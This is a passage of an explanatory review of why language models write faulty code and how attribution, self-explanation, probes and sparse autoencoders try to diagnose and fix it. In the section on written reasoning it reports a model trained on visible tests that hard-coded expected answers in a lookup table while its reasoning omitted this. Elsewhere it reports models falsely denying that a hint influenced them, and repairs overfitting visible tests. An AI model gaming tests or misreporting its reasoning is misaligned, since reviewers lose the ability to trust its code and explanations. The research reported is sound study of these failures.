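Even with the right page in the prompt, a model may still rely on what it learned in training. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that models did this more when the task was easier and the model was larger. Ashik and colleagues found that the smallest models ignored updates most often, so the effect of size is unclear. For private libraries, which a model has never seen, *To See is Not to Master* (2026) reports that adding usage examples to the prompt improved all 16 measures, but by less than training the model on such examples.

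A team can store its corrections in a *context file*, such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 real tasks. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, but this could be chance. Files written by a model lowered it slightly. Context files increased the cost by more than 20 percent on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller study of three Python projects, also found no measurable gain in correctness, although one way of supplying the file reduced unnecessary test runs.

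A rule about `torch.svd()` could still work despite both results. The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study generally followed the instructions in the files, but the instructions seldom affected whether the agents solved the task, and following them took extra testing and exploration. A short rule that states the two-line replacement is the kind of content the researchers still recommend.

### Forbidding tokens during generation

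*Constrained decoding* prevents certain errors while the model is generating code. After the model proposes a token, a checker determines whether the program so far, including that token, could still be completed into a valid program. If not, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again. An ordinary compiler can't make this check because it rejects nearly every unfinished program.

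Checking grammar alone prevents few compilation errors. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that only 6 percent of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, were syntax errors. Most of the rest were type errors, so their checker tracks types. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, but `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs a string. The checker rejects `, 10)`, which would leave the number as the argument, and accepts `.toString()`, which converts it to a string.

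Across six models, this more than halved the compilation errors in newly written programs. It raised the share that passed the tests by 3.5 percent in relative terms, and by 37 percent when the task was to repair a program that did not compile. Generation took 39 to 52 percent longer.

These gains depend on when the constraint applies. The checker covered only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept the model's unconstrained program whenever it compiled and used constrained decoding only when it didn't. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same checker to every program, and correctness fell, from 82.3 to 72.3 percent for Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval at a low temperature.

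This happened because the checker rejected valid code. One small model, writing without constraints, produced 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker rejected 982 of them. In one, the model calls a function `isPalindrome` that it defines further down, which TypeScript allows but the checker does not. Under constraint, the model had already written `is` and had to complete the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

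Biagiola and colleagues then tried constrained decoding on TOML, a configuration format simple enough for a complete checker. It improved correctness by 2.5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54 percent for a 2-billion-parameter model. For a full programming language, it seems safer to apply the constraint only after a program fails to compile.

A project could likewise forbid `svd` directly after `torch.` if it has access to the token probabilities, which users of closed models often lack. The model would then probably continue with `linalg`. But the line would already contain the name `V`, and ordinary type rules can't distinguish V from Vᴴ because both are tensors.

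### Coding agents and patches that pass the tests

A coding agent runs the repair loop by itself, editing files, running commands and reading their output, often for dozens of steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined the records of agents working on the command line and found that they had recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs. While recovery was still possible, agents responded to at least one sign of error in 92 percent of successful runs, compared with 37 percent of failed ones. Harder tasks may give less obvious signs, so the difference does not prove that ignoring errors caused the failures. Most failed runs continued long after they could no longer succeed.

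Agents are much worse at finding faults that no message reports, such as a transposed V that no test covers. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) collected changes to 35 open-source projects in which maintainers later found and fixed a defect that the original task had not mentioned. Eleven models solved 60.7 percent of the stated tasks on average, but avoided the later defect only 14.8 percent of the time.

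Repairing a program until it passes its tests can also overfit it to those tests. Misra and colleagues showed models the results of one set of tests and judged the repaired programs on another, hidden set. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 49.1 to 76.8 percent on the visible tests, but only from 48.5 to 63.4 percent on the hidden ones. The gap between the two success rates widened for every model.

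In program repair research, a patch is *plausible* if it passes the available tests and *correct* if it also behaves like the reference solution. Estimates of the difference come mainly from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with the projects' own tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75 percent of the patches by an agent using GPT-4 passed the tests but were wrong, and another in which 7.8 percent of the plausible patches from three systems were wrong.

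Stricter tests give a higher estimate of how many passing patches are wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests for code that the existing tests never ran, then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed and added tests to catch those. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before (about 20 percent). Some rejections may be mistaken, since a test can check for a detail of the reference solution that the task never required. *SWE-ABS* had already corrected such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks. An audit by OpenAI found the same problem in the benchmark's original tests, so correct patches can fail those too.

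A test of `svd_basis` that checks only the shape of the result would accept both V and Vᴴ. A better test would use points along a known line and check that the first axis is parallel to that line, in either direction.

### What the repair leaves unchanged

The weights are unchanged, so the model is as likely as before to write `torch.svd()` in a new session with the original prompt, and the user has to correct the line again. A context file supplies the correction automatically, but only in projects that contain the file, and the agent has to process it on every task.

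The repair also reveals almost nothing about why the model made the mistake. If the second attempt contains `torch.linalg.svd()`, the first may have failed because of outdated code in the training data, the name `V` earlier in the line, or chance in sampling. Some repair loops ask the model to explain its mistake, but the explanation does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the line.

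Many users need only a reviewed program that passes its tests. Someone who wants the main axis of one point cloud gains nothing from a model that would write the function correctly next time. Programmers also accept corrections from colleagues without asking how they thought of them. These are good reasons to start with the program, provided that someone reviews it, because many wrong patches pass their tests. They are less convincing for a provider whose model writes the same error for thousands of users who may never check.

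## Asking why the model wrote a line

Someone who has corrected `torch.svd()` in a program may still want to know why the model wrote it, for instance to judge whether the next file will contain the same call. There are two ways to investigate this without decoding the model's internal features. *Attribution* measures how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Self-explanation* means asking the model why it wrote the line.

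### Scoring the tokens in a prompt

The simplest kind of attribution removes part of the prompt and checks how the output changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives each prompt token the score

score = log [ p(response | whole prompt) / p(response | prompt without the token) ]

A score of 0 means the token made no difference, and a positive score means it made the response more likely. To explain a whole line, one can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does. Such *perturbation* methods need many runs of the model. They can also miss a cause that occurs twice, because removing one copy leaves the other.

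*Gradient* methods need the weights, but score all tokens at once. The gradient of the output with respect to a token's vector gives the effect of a very small change in that vector. The simplest score multiplies the gradient by the vector, a product that some editing methods also use to choose neurons. A gradient may say little about larger changes, however. *Integrated Gradients* therefore starts from a baseline b, such as a vector of zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight path from b to the actual input x:

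score of coordinate i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for i along the path

If the model f is smooth along the path, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so they divide the whole change in the output among the inputs. Nguyen found that the scores did not reliably add up to this difference in a model that sends each token to only some of its feed-forward parts (*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, 2026). The choice of parts changed along the path, and keeping it fixed made the error much smaller.

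The result also depends on which output you score. Suppose the model has written `U, S, V = torch.` in `svd_basis(points)` and ranks `svd` above `linalg`. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token removed | p(`svd`) | p(`linalg`) | Score for `svd` | Score for `svd` over `linalg` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | | |
| `points` | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| `svd_basis` | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0 |
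| `V` | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Scoring `svd` alone would mark the function's name most strongly. But removing the name halves the probability of both calls, so the name makes a decomposition more likely without favoring either call. The last column instead uses the ratio of the two probabilities, which identifies `V` as the reason for preferring the old call.

A developer could test this by starting the line with `U, S, Vh =` and letting the model continue. *TokenScope* (2026) presents a tool for such experiments that shows the most likely alternatives to a generated token, lets the user substitute one, and continues generating from there. If the model then writes the new call, the developer can put the naming convention in the project's context file. If `svd` remains more likely whichever token the developer removes, the preference probably comes from training, and the developer has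 to add documentation to the prompt or change the model.

### Tokens the model wrote itself

In this example, `V` comes from the model's own earlier output, not the original prompt. Many attribution methods handle this badly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeciX* that these methods were designed for classifiers, which have a single output, and ignore dependencies between output tokens. A closing bracket, for instance, depends more on the opening bracket before it than on anything in the user's request.

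Nguyen measured this effect in a small language model answering 120 general questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the attribution, and the question received 25 percent. Concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir". To find which English word led to "noir", one has to keep the earlier French words fixed and divide the score among the prompt tokens only, which identifies "black".

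The two analyses can suggest different repairs. An attribution that includes the model's own tokens might lead the developer to change the start of the line, while one restricted to the prompt might lead to an edit earlier in the function. But keeping `V` fixed hides how the prompt led the model to write `V`. DeciX tries to recover that path in four steps:

1. It makes 500 variants of the input, each with 20 percent of the tokens replaced at random.
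2. It runs the model on each variant and records which of the original output tokens remain.
3. For each output token, it fits a model similar to a logistic regression. This predicts whether the token remains, given which input tokens are present and whether the preceding output token remained.
4. It divides the weight of the preceding output token among the input tokens, in proportion to their own weights for that token.

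DeciX needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on closed models. Chen and colleagues checked its explanations by replacing the marked tokens, which should change the output, and by keeping only the marked tokens, which should preserve it. DeciX did better than the four other methods that work without access to the weights, on three small and now old models. But of the earlier output tokens, its regression includes only the last one, so the influence of `V` on `svd` would have to pass through the equals sign, `torch` and the dot. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) passes influence through all earlier tokens instead.

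### Code rationales

A *rationale* is a small set of tokens that is sufficient for a prediction. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, use rationales to study code models. Trying every possible set would take too long, so their method, CodeQ, builds one greedily:

1. Start with no context at all.
2. For each earlier token, compute the probability of the target given that token and those already chosen.
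3. Add the token that gives the highest probability.
4. Repeat until the chosen tokens are enough for the model to make the same prediction.

In one example, the rationale for `else` consisted of `Python`, `if`, `If`, a line break, `self`, `context` and `=`. The `if` makes sense, but the rest is hard to interpret. CodeQ therefore assigns each token to a syntactic category, such as loops, conditionals or operators, and combines the results from thousands of predictions.

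The search gives the model fragments with most of the text missing. An ordinary model handles these erratically, so the researchers first had to fine-tune the model on inputs with randomly dropped tokens. The rationales therefore describe the fine-tuned model, which may differ from the original, and nobody can obtain them for a closed model.

In about 12,000 sequences from a model with 110 million parameters, structural elements and expressions appeared in rationales far more often than loops or conditionals. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies on shallow syntax more than on program logic. The counts are weak evidence for this because they are not adjusted for how common each category is in code, and most programs contain few loops. When the prompt included the start of a function body, loop tokens in rationales had a higher median probability than structural tokens (0.092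 against 0.064).

Thirty-seven students and researchers also marked the tokens they thought were responsible for ten outputs, eight of them wrong. The Jaccard similarity between their choices and the rationales was 0.074 for Python completions and 0.306 for Java tests. This measure is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two sets, so two sets of seven tokens with one in common would score 1/13, or about 0.077. The rationales could still be right despite the low agreement, since a model may use different clues from a person. Of the participants, 84 percent thought CodeQ would help them interpret outputs and 56 percent thought it would help with debugging, but the study did not test whether it did.

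For `torch.svd()`, a rationale might contain `svd_basis`, `torch` and `V`. Grouping these tokens by syntax would discard the specific names, which are the useful part, because all three are identifiers and so is `svd`. The grouped results are better for describing a model's general tendencies than for correcting a single call.

### Testing whether a property of the input matters

A developer may also suspect a broader cause, such as old-fashioned code around the call. Wang and colleagues' results seem to support this, since models wrote the old call far more often when the surrounding code came from functions that used it than from functions that used the new one. But the two groups of functions may differ in other ways, such as length or subject. Such a difference is called a *confounder* if it influences both the suspected cause and the outcome.

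Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, developed *do_code* to separate causes from such coincidences. The analyst

1. draws a graph of the assumed causes, with a treatment T (the suspected cause), an outcome Y and confounders Z;
2. derives from the graph a formula for the effect of T alone;
3. estimates this effect from data;
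4. tests the estimate, for example by replacing T with a random variable, which should bring the effect close to zero, or by removing a random part of the data, which should leave it unchanged.

When the graph contains all the confounders, the formula in step 2 is

p(Y | do(T)) = Σ p(Y | T, z) · p(z), summed over all values z of the confounders

It compares cases with the same z and then averages over z. Here do(T) means that someone sets T to a value, as in an experiment, whereas conditioning on T only selects the cases where T happens to have that value.

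One test examined whether a model predicts code less well when the code contains a bug. Bugginess and prediction error seemed to be related, with an association of about 0.67 on the measure used. Adjusting for confounders such as the number of tokens gave an estimated effect of about −0.0002, which is practically zero. The number of tokens was strongly related to the error in both buggy and corrected code. A developer who relied on the first figure might have spent time removing bugs from prompts without improving the model's predictions.

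In the PyTorch case, T could be the variable names `U, S, V`, Y the deprecated call, and Z the age of the project, because older projects may contain both the old names and other outdated calls. The estimate would apply to prompts on average, not to one line, and a confounder missing from the graph can still distort it. For variable names, it is simpler to rename them in each prompt and run the model again. The statistical method is more useful for factors like a project's age, which nobody can change while keeping everything else the same.

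### Asking the model

A user can ask a model what its code does or why it wrote the code that way. Anyone can check a description of what the code does against the program and the documentation. For example, the documentation contradicts the claim that the third output of `torch.linalg.svd()` has the main axes in its columns. But the program can't confirm or refute the claim that the model chose `torch.svd()` for compatibility with older versions. A *faithful* explanation has to describe the computation that ranked `svd` above `linalg`, and a sensible reason may have played no part in that computation.

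*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt a model's explanation of its own code. A model generates its explanation by the same process as any other text, with no separate record of how it reached the decision. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision, and models may invent reasons or give the ones a user seems to want. The first argument isn't conclusive, because attention still gives the model access to activations from earlier tokens in the same conversation. Experiments are needed to test whether the model uses those activations to explain itself.

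*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an encouraging result. Other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately when they were given its explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that the explanations contained information about how the models decide. But most of the errors remained, and an explanation can help predict behaviour without describing the computation behind it.

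A user can also ask for an explanation that is easy to test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompting the models with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but less likely to change the decision. An explanation can thus become more convincing but less faithful. For `svd_basis`, the user could ask for the smallest change to the prompt that would make the model write `torch.linalg.svd()`, then run the changed prompt. This requires no access to the weights, and if the model doesn't write that call, the explanation was wrong.

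### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could make such explanations accurate. They found the right answers by experimenting on a model, then fine-tuned a copy of it to give those answers in words. The three tasks were describing what kind of text activates a given direction in the residual stream, predicting the effect of replacing an activation, and predicting the effect of removing part of the input.

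In the last task, the multiple-choice questions included a hint such as "Hint: A". The model had to state whether the hint changed its answer, and what the answer would be. An explanation counted as correct only if both parts were right.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of replacing an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
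| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Without training, Qwen reported an effect of the hint in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half. When the hint mattered, a user who asked Qwen about it would usually have received a false denial.

After training, Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing its own computations. Llama-3.1-8B also described its own directions better than a 70-billion-parameter version described them. The difference was small for directions of the kind used in training, but large for whole activations, where the smaller model scored 49.7 out of 100 and the larger one at most 33.8. Part of the advantage may come from the explaining model having activations similar to those it explains, since closely related models explained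 a model almost as well as it explained itself.

None of these tasks involved writing code, and each hint question had a single letter as its answer. Training a model to explain its choice of `torch.svd()` would first require many experiments that remove parts of code prompts. For one faulty line, it is easier to run the experiment directly. Training could be worthwhile for a provider that wants to give many users quick explanations, but the researchers advise checking such explanations by experiment when much depends on them.

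### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they write the program, but this text is not always a record of how they chose the code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an example. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it for passing visible tests. It often learned to put the expected answers in a lookup table, which passed those tests but failed hidden ones. With ordinary training, its written reasoning frequently contained only general remarks about debugging and did not mention the table. Three modified training methods made the model mention the table more often, but didn't necessarily stop it from cheating. When the reasoning does reveal a shortcut, a reviewer can still use it to reject the program.

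In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) gave 100 programming tasks to six models and had 21 people assess the quality of the written reasoning. The most common fault was incompleteness, such as leaving out something the task required. Completeness is separate from faithfulness. Reasoning that never considers whether `torch.svd()` is deprecated is incomplete, but it may accurately reflect the model's computation if deprecation played no part in it.

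### Whether explanations help programmers find errors

The best evidence on explanations of what code does comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 86 Python programmers judged whether generated *assertions*, statements that stop a program if a condition is false, correctly described a function. Some assertions came with an English comment, which could be accurate or inaccurate.

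In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The generated assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it can be wrong for a list that contains the same number twice. Errors like this are easy to miss. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

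The comments did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers were less likely to make correct judgments with inaccurate comments than with accurate ones, and inaccurate comments raised their confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. A poor explanation can therefore be worse for a reviewer than none. The functions were short and the programmers could not run tests, so the results may not apply to ordinary code review.

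Explanations also affect whether people accept code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which AI-written comments influenced how much of the generated code they adopted, whatever their experience. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that fuller explanations increased 34 participants' trust in an AI reviewer, but those given the fullest explanations rejected more of its recommendations than those given moderate ones. The study was not designed to test whether people could spot wrong recommendations, so it does not show whether the added trust was justified.

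Another approach is to highlight the tokens that deserve attention. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three faulty completions to correct, with ten minutes for each. Each completion had a different kind of highlighting. One kind marked tokens the model had assigned a low probability. Another marked tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same completion.

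| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% |
| Tokens that others had edited | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% |

Highlighting low-probability code gave no benefit. Programmers worked significantly faster with highlights based on edits than with those based on probability, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. A low probability often means only that the model had several good options, such as when it names a variable. The edit-based highlights show what good highlighting could achieve, but they required people to have already corrected the same programs. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) aims to estimate which lines and tokens of new code need repair, using a collection of faulty programs with minimal corrections.

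Highlighting based on probability might also miss the outdated `torch.svd()` call, because a model can assign very high probability to a call that is common in its training data. HiLDe, an assistant from Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), addresses this by highlighting tokens where a different choice would affect the program's behaviour. The code model completes the line with each likely alternative to a token, and a second model judges whether the behaviour would change. HiLDe shows the alternatives with short explanations. In code that stores a password, for instance, it highlights the choice of hash function and offers stronger ones.

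Eighteen participants, 16 of them students, solved security tasks with HiLDe and with an ordinary assistant. They produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code. Because HiLDe combines highlights, alternatives and explanations, it is unclear which helped most. HiLDe could show `torch.linalg.svd()` as an alternative to `torch.svd()`, but only if `linalg` was among the most likely tokens and the second model identified the difference as important.

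### Programs that come with justifications

If readers can't reliably judge an explanation, software might check it for them. In *Position: Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose that coding systems explain the programs they write. These justifications should have *cognitive alignment*, meaning that people who can't read the code can follow them, and *semantic faithfulness*, meaning that they accurately reflect the system's internal process and that software can verify them against the code.

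The main example is a server that should accept only .png files as profile pictures. A faulty program checks the file name but saves the file even when the check fails. Suppose the model classifies this program as safe, and attribution shows that the classification depends on the presence of the `if` statement. The proposed system would turn this reasoning into a formal rule, compare it with what the program does on each execution path, and find the path on which a forbidden file still gets saved.

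The proposal would also reward a model during training for a justification that discusses the .png restriction, and for giving consistent justifications for two versions of a program that behave alike. The checks would need attribution that reliably connects each statement to the right part of the code, a way to translate the statements into rules, and a formal description of what the program does. Xu and colleagues present no experiments and note that existing tests of whether written reasoning is faithful cover only simple tasks.

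*Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) suggests building the justification as a tree. At the top is the claim that the program is adequate. The system divides it into smaller claims that together should imply it, and continues until it reaches claims that a tool or an outside source can check. For the corrected `svd_basis`, the tree could look like this:

- The function returns the main axes as columns.
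  - The code subtracts the centre before the decomposition.
  - `torch.linalg.svd()` returns the axes as the rows of `Vh`.
  - The code transposes `Vh` before returning it.

A program analyser could check the claims about subtraction and transposition, and PyTorch's documentation supports the one about `Vh`. If the model had forgotten to transpose, the last claim would be false, even though the program would run without an error message. Someone would still have to describe what the rows and columns mean, because PyTorch's types do not record it.

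Successfully checking a justification against the program would show that the code does what the justification claims, but not why the model wrote it. A model could write a call because it was common in the training data and then produce a correct justification for it. That justification would be enough for a user who needs a working function, but it would not help a developer predict which call the model will write next time.

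## Detecting and correcting bugs from the model's activations

A model's activations may contain information about whether its code is wrong, even when the code shows no sign of the error. A function that confuses V with Vᴴ runs without an error message, so a detector based on activations could alert a reviewer when no test covers the mistake. Changing the activations during generation might prevent the mistake. Researchers have tried both approaches on small models and short programs. They can predict failures to some extent but have little evidence that they can repair them.

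### Probing for correctness

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It can be just a single direction in activation space. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) extracted a direction for correctness by comparing activations for correct and incorrect programs that attempt the same task. On four models, ranking candidate programs along this direction worked better than ranking them by the model's assigned probability or its stated confidence.

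One way to compute such a direction is to subtract averages:

direction = average activation for correct programs − average activation for incorrect programs

A new program's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depends on such choices. For four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it measured how often the correct program scored highest among four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

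Subtracting averages was generally the best way to compute the direction, but the best options for the other design choices varied. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use libraries such as NumPy and pandas, averaging the activations over the whole program gave 71 to 77 percent accuracy, while using only the last token gave 48 to 54 percent. The last token did better on HumanEval, with 65 to 75 percent accuracy compared with 50 to 64 percent for the average.

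The direction also depends on the programs used to compute it. Two programs for the same task usually differ in style as well as correctness, so the researchers made pairs that differed only in one fault. They made small edits to correct programs, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and kept the versions that failed the tests. A direction computed from such pairs on BigCodeBench separated new pairs with 83.3 percent accuracy. When it was used to choose among four independently written candidates, accuracy fell to 19.6 percent, below chance. On HumanEval, the equivalent direction still reached 47.6 percent.

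A developer could make similar pairs from `svd_basis`, with and without the line that transposes Vᴴ. A probe trained on them might recognize a missing transposition in that function but not help choose between two different implementations.

Some probes predict failure before the model has written any code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, using 444 programming tasks and a model with 4 billion parameters. The model solved 40.1 percent of the tasks on its first attempt. The probe's *AUROC* was 0.881, which means it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 88 percent of the time. Chance would be 50 percent.

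Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842. It can't have detected a bug, because the model had not yet written the program. It may have detected the difficulty of the task, which Di Cicco adjusted for only through prompt length. Such a probe could help a team decide which programs to review first, but it can't identify the faulty line.

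A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes that an external classifier may recover an answer that the model's remaining layers can't decode from the same activation. Any probe trained on test results would also classify `torch.svd()` as correct as long as the function still runs.

### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires labelled examples of the property in question. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead looks for many directions at once, without labels. It is a small second network that tries to separate the concepts that superposition mixes together. Its first part, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths:

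fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are many more features than dimensions in x, but only a few should be active at a time. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights of both parts to minimize

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

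The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so the network uses few of them for each activation. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

In the earlier example with three concepts A, B and C in two dimensions, suppose the SAE uses the concept directions as both encoder weights and decoder directions, with no constants. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (1, 0). One active feature now represents what two polysemantic neurons represented before. If A and B are both present, the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original. SAEs for real models also make reconstruction errors.

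The best-known early example of a feature for bugs comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active when the variable `right` was misspelled as `rihgt` in a Python function. It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid arguments, but not to misspellings in English prose.

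The researchers then set the feature's strength by hand. With a high value, the model responded to a correct program by inventing an error message. With a strongly negative value, the model was given a faulty program and predicted the output it would have produced without the bug. In one case, when the prompt ended with `>>>`, Python's input prompt, the model rewrote the program without the bug. They cautioned that this depended on the details of the prompt. They gave only a few examples and no success rate, so the experiment shows that the feature can influence how the model treats errors but doesn't show that changing it reliably corrects them.

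A mistake as specific as using `torch.svd()` may have no feature of its own. In the same study, common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. The researchers estimate that an SAE would need around a billion working features to have one for a concept occurring once in a billion tokens. Even the largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

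### An alarm for wrong programs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) tested whether SAE features could warn of errors and help correct them. They used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and the MBPP benchmark, which has three tests for each problem. The prompt contained the problem, the tests and a comment introducing the solution. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests.

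They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, so this alarm, like Di Cicco's probe, predicts failure before the program exists. Existing SAEs for all 26 layers supplied the features. Tahimic and Cheng first removed features that were often active in general text. To find an alarm, they then compared each remaining feature's strength, when active, between prompts that led to wrong programs and prompts that led to right ones:

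t = (average for wrong programs − average for right programs) / standard error of the difference

The alarm was the feature with the highest t, which was in layer 19. Half of the problems were used to select features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest to test the results.

The alarm had a recall of 0.985, which means it fired for 98.5 percent of the wrong programs. Its precision was 0.703, so 70.3 percent of the programs it flagged were wrong. The F1 score combines the two:

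F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the feature reliably predicts errors. But the model solved only 29.9 percent of the problems, so 70.1 percent of its programs were wrong. A detector that flags every program as wrong would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.701. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.701 / 1.701, or 0.824, slightly higher than the SAE feature's.

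| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature for wrong programs | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Calling every program wrong | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| SAE feature for right programs | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Calling every program right | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 388 programs, 272 of them wrong. With those counts, the alarm would have flagged 381 programs, and four of the seven it didn't flag would have been wrong. A reviewer relying on it would have to check nearly every program and still couldn't trust the few it cleared.

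The high F1 therefore doesn't support the claim of reliability. The AUROC is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on the share of wrong programs, and at about 0.6 it indicates a weak signal. A higher threshold would flag fewer programs, but no threshold can make detection reliable with a signal this weak.

The same comparison also undermines Tahimic and Cheng's conclusion that the model represents errors but not correctness. They based it on their feature for right programs, which had an F1 of only 0.504. Right programs were much rarer than wrong ones, so calling every program right would score 0.460. Relative to this baseline, the feature for right programs did better than the alarm. Both had an AUROC of about 0.6.

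Tahimic and Cheng also report that the alarm's F1 rose to 0.986 when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.4, which they take as a sign of robustness. The rise may instead reflect a larger share of wrong programs, which a high temperature usually produces. If 97 percent were wrong, an alarm that always fires would score about the same. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, which solved 38.4 percent of the problems, the alarm scored 0.772, compared with 0.762 for an alarm that always fires.

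### Steering towards right programs

To correct programs, Tahimic and Cheng steered the model, which means adding a direction to its residual stream during generation:

steered activation = x + α × d

They chose the direction d with a different measure, the share of correct programs for which a feature was active minus the share of incorrect programs for which it was. The best feature, in layer 16, scored 0.221. They set the strength α to 29, the value in their search that corrected the largest number of incorrect programs.

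In one successful case, the model had to count the characters in a string but wrote a function that returned zero for each of them. With steering, it wrote a loop that counted them. Overall, steering fixed 4.04 percent of the wrong programs and broke 14.66 percent of the right ones. In 1,000 programs with the same failure rate, the effect would be:

fixed: 701 × 0.0404 ≈ 28

broken: 299 × 0.1466 ≈ 44

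The steered model would solve 16 fewer problems, and its pass rate would fall from 29.9 to about 28.3 percent. The search for α counted only the programs that steering corrected, not those it broke, so a weaker intervention might do less damage.

Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the alarm predicts an error. With this alarm, that would make almost no difference, because it fired for all but about three of the 116 correct programs in the test set. Selective steering could therefore have saved at most about three of the 17 correct programs that steering broke.

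They also changed the weights so that the model could no longer write the chosen direction into the residual stream. For every matrix W that writes to the stream, and a direction d of length 1, they removed the part of W's output that lies along d:

new W = W − W dᵀd

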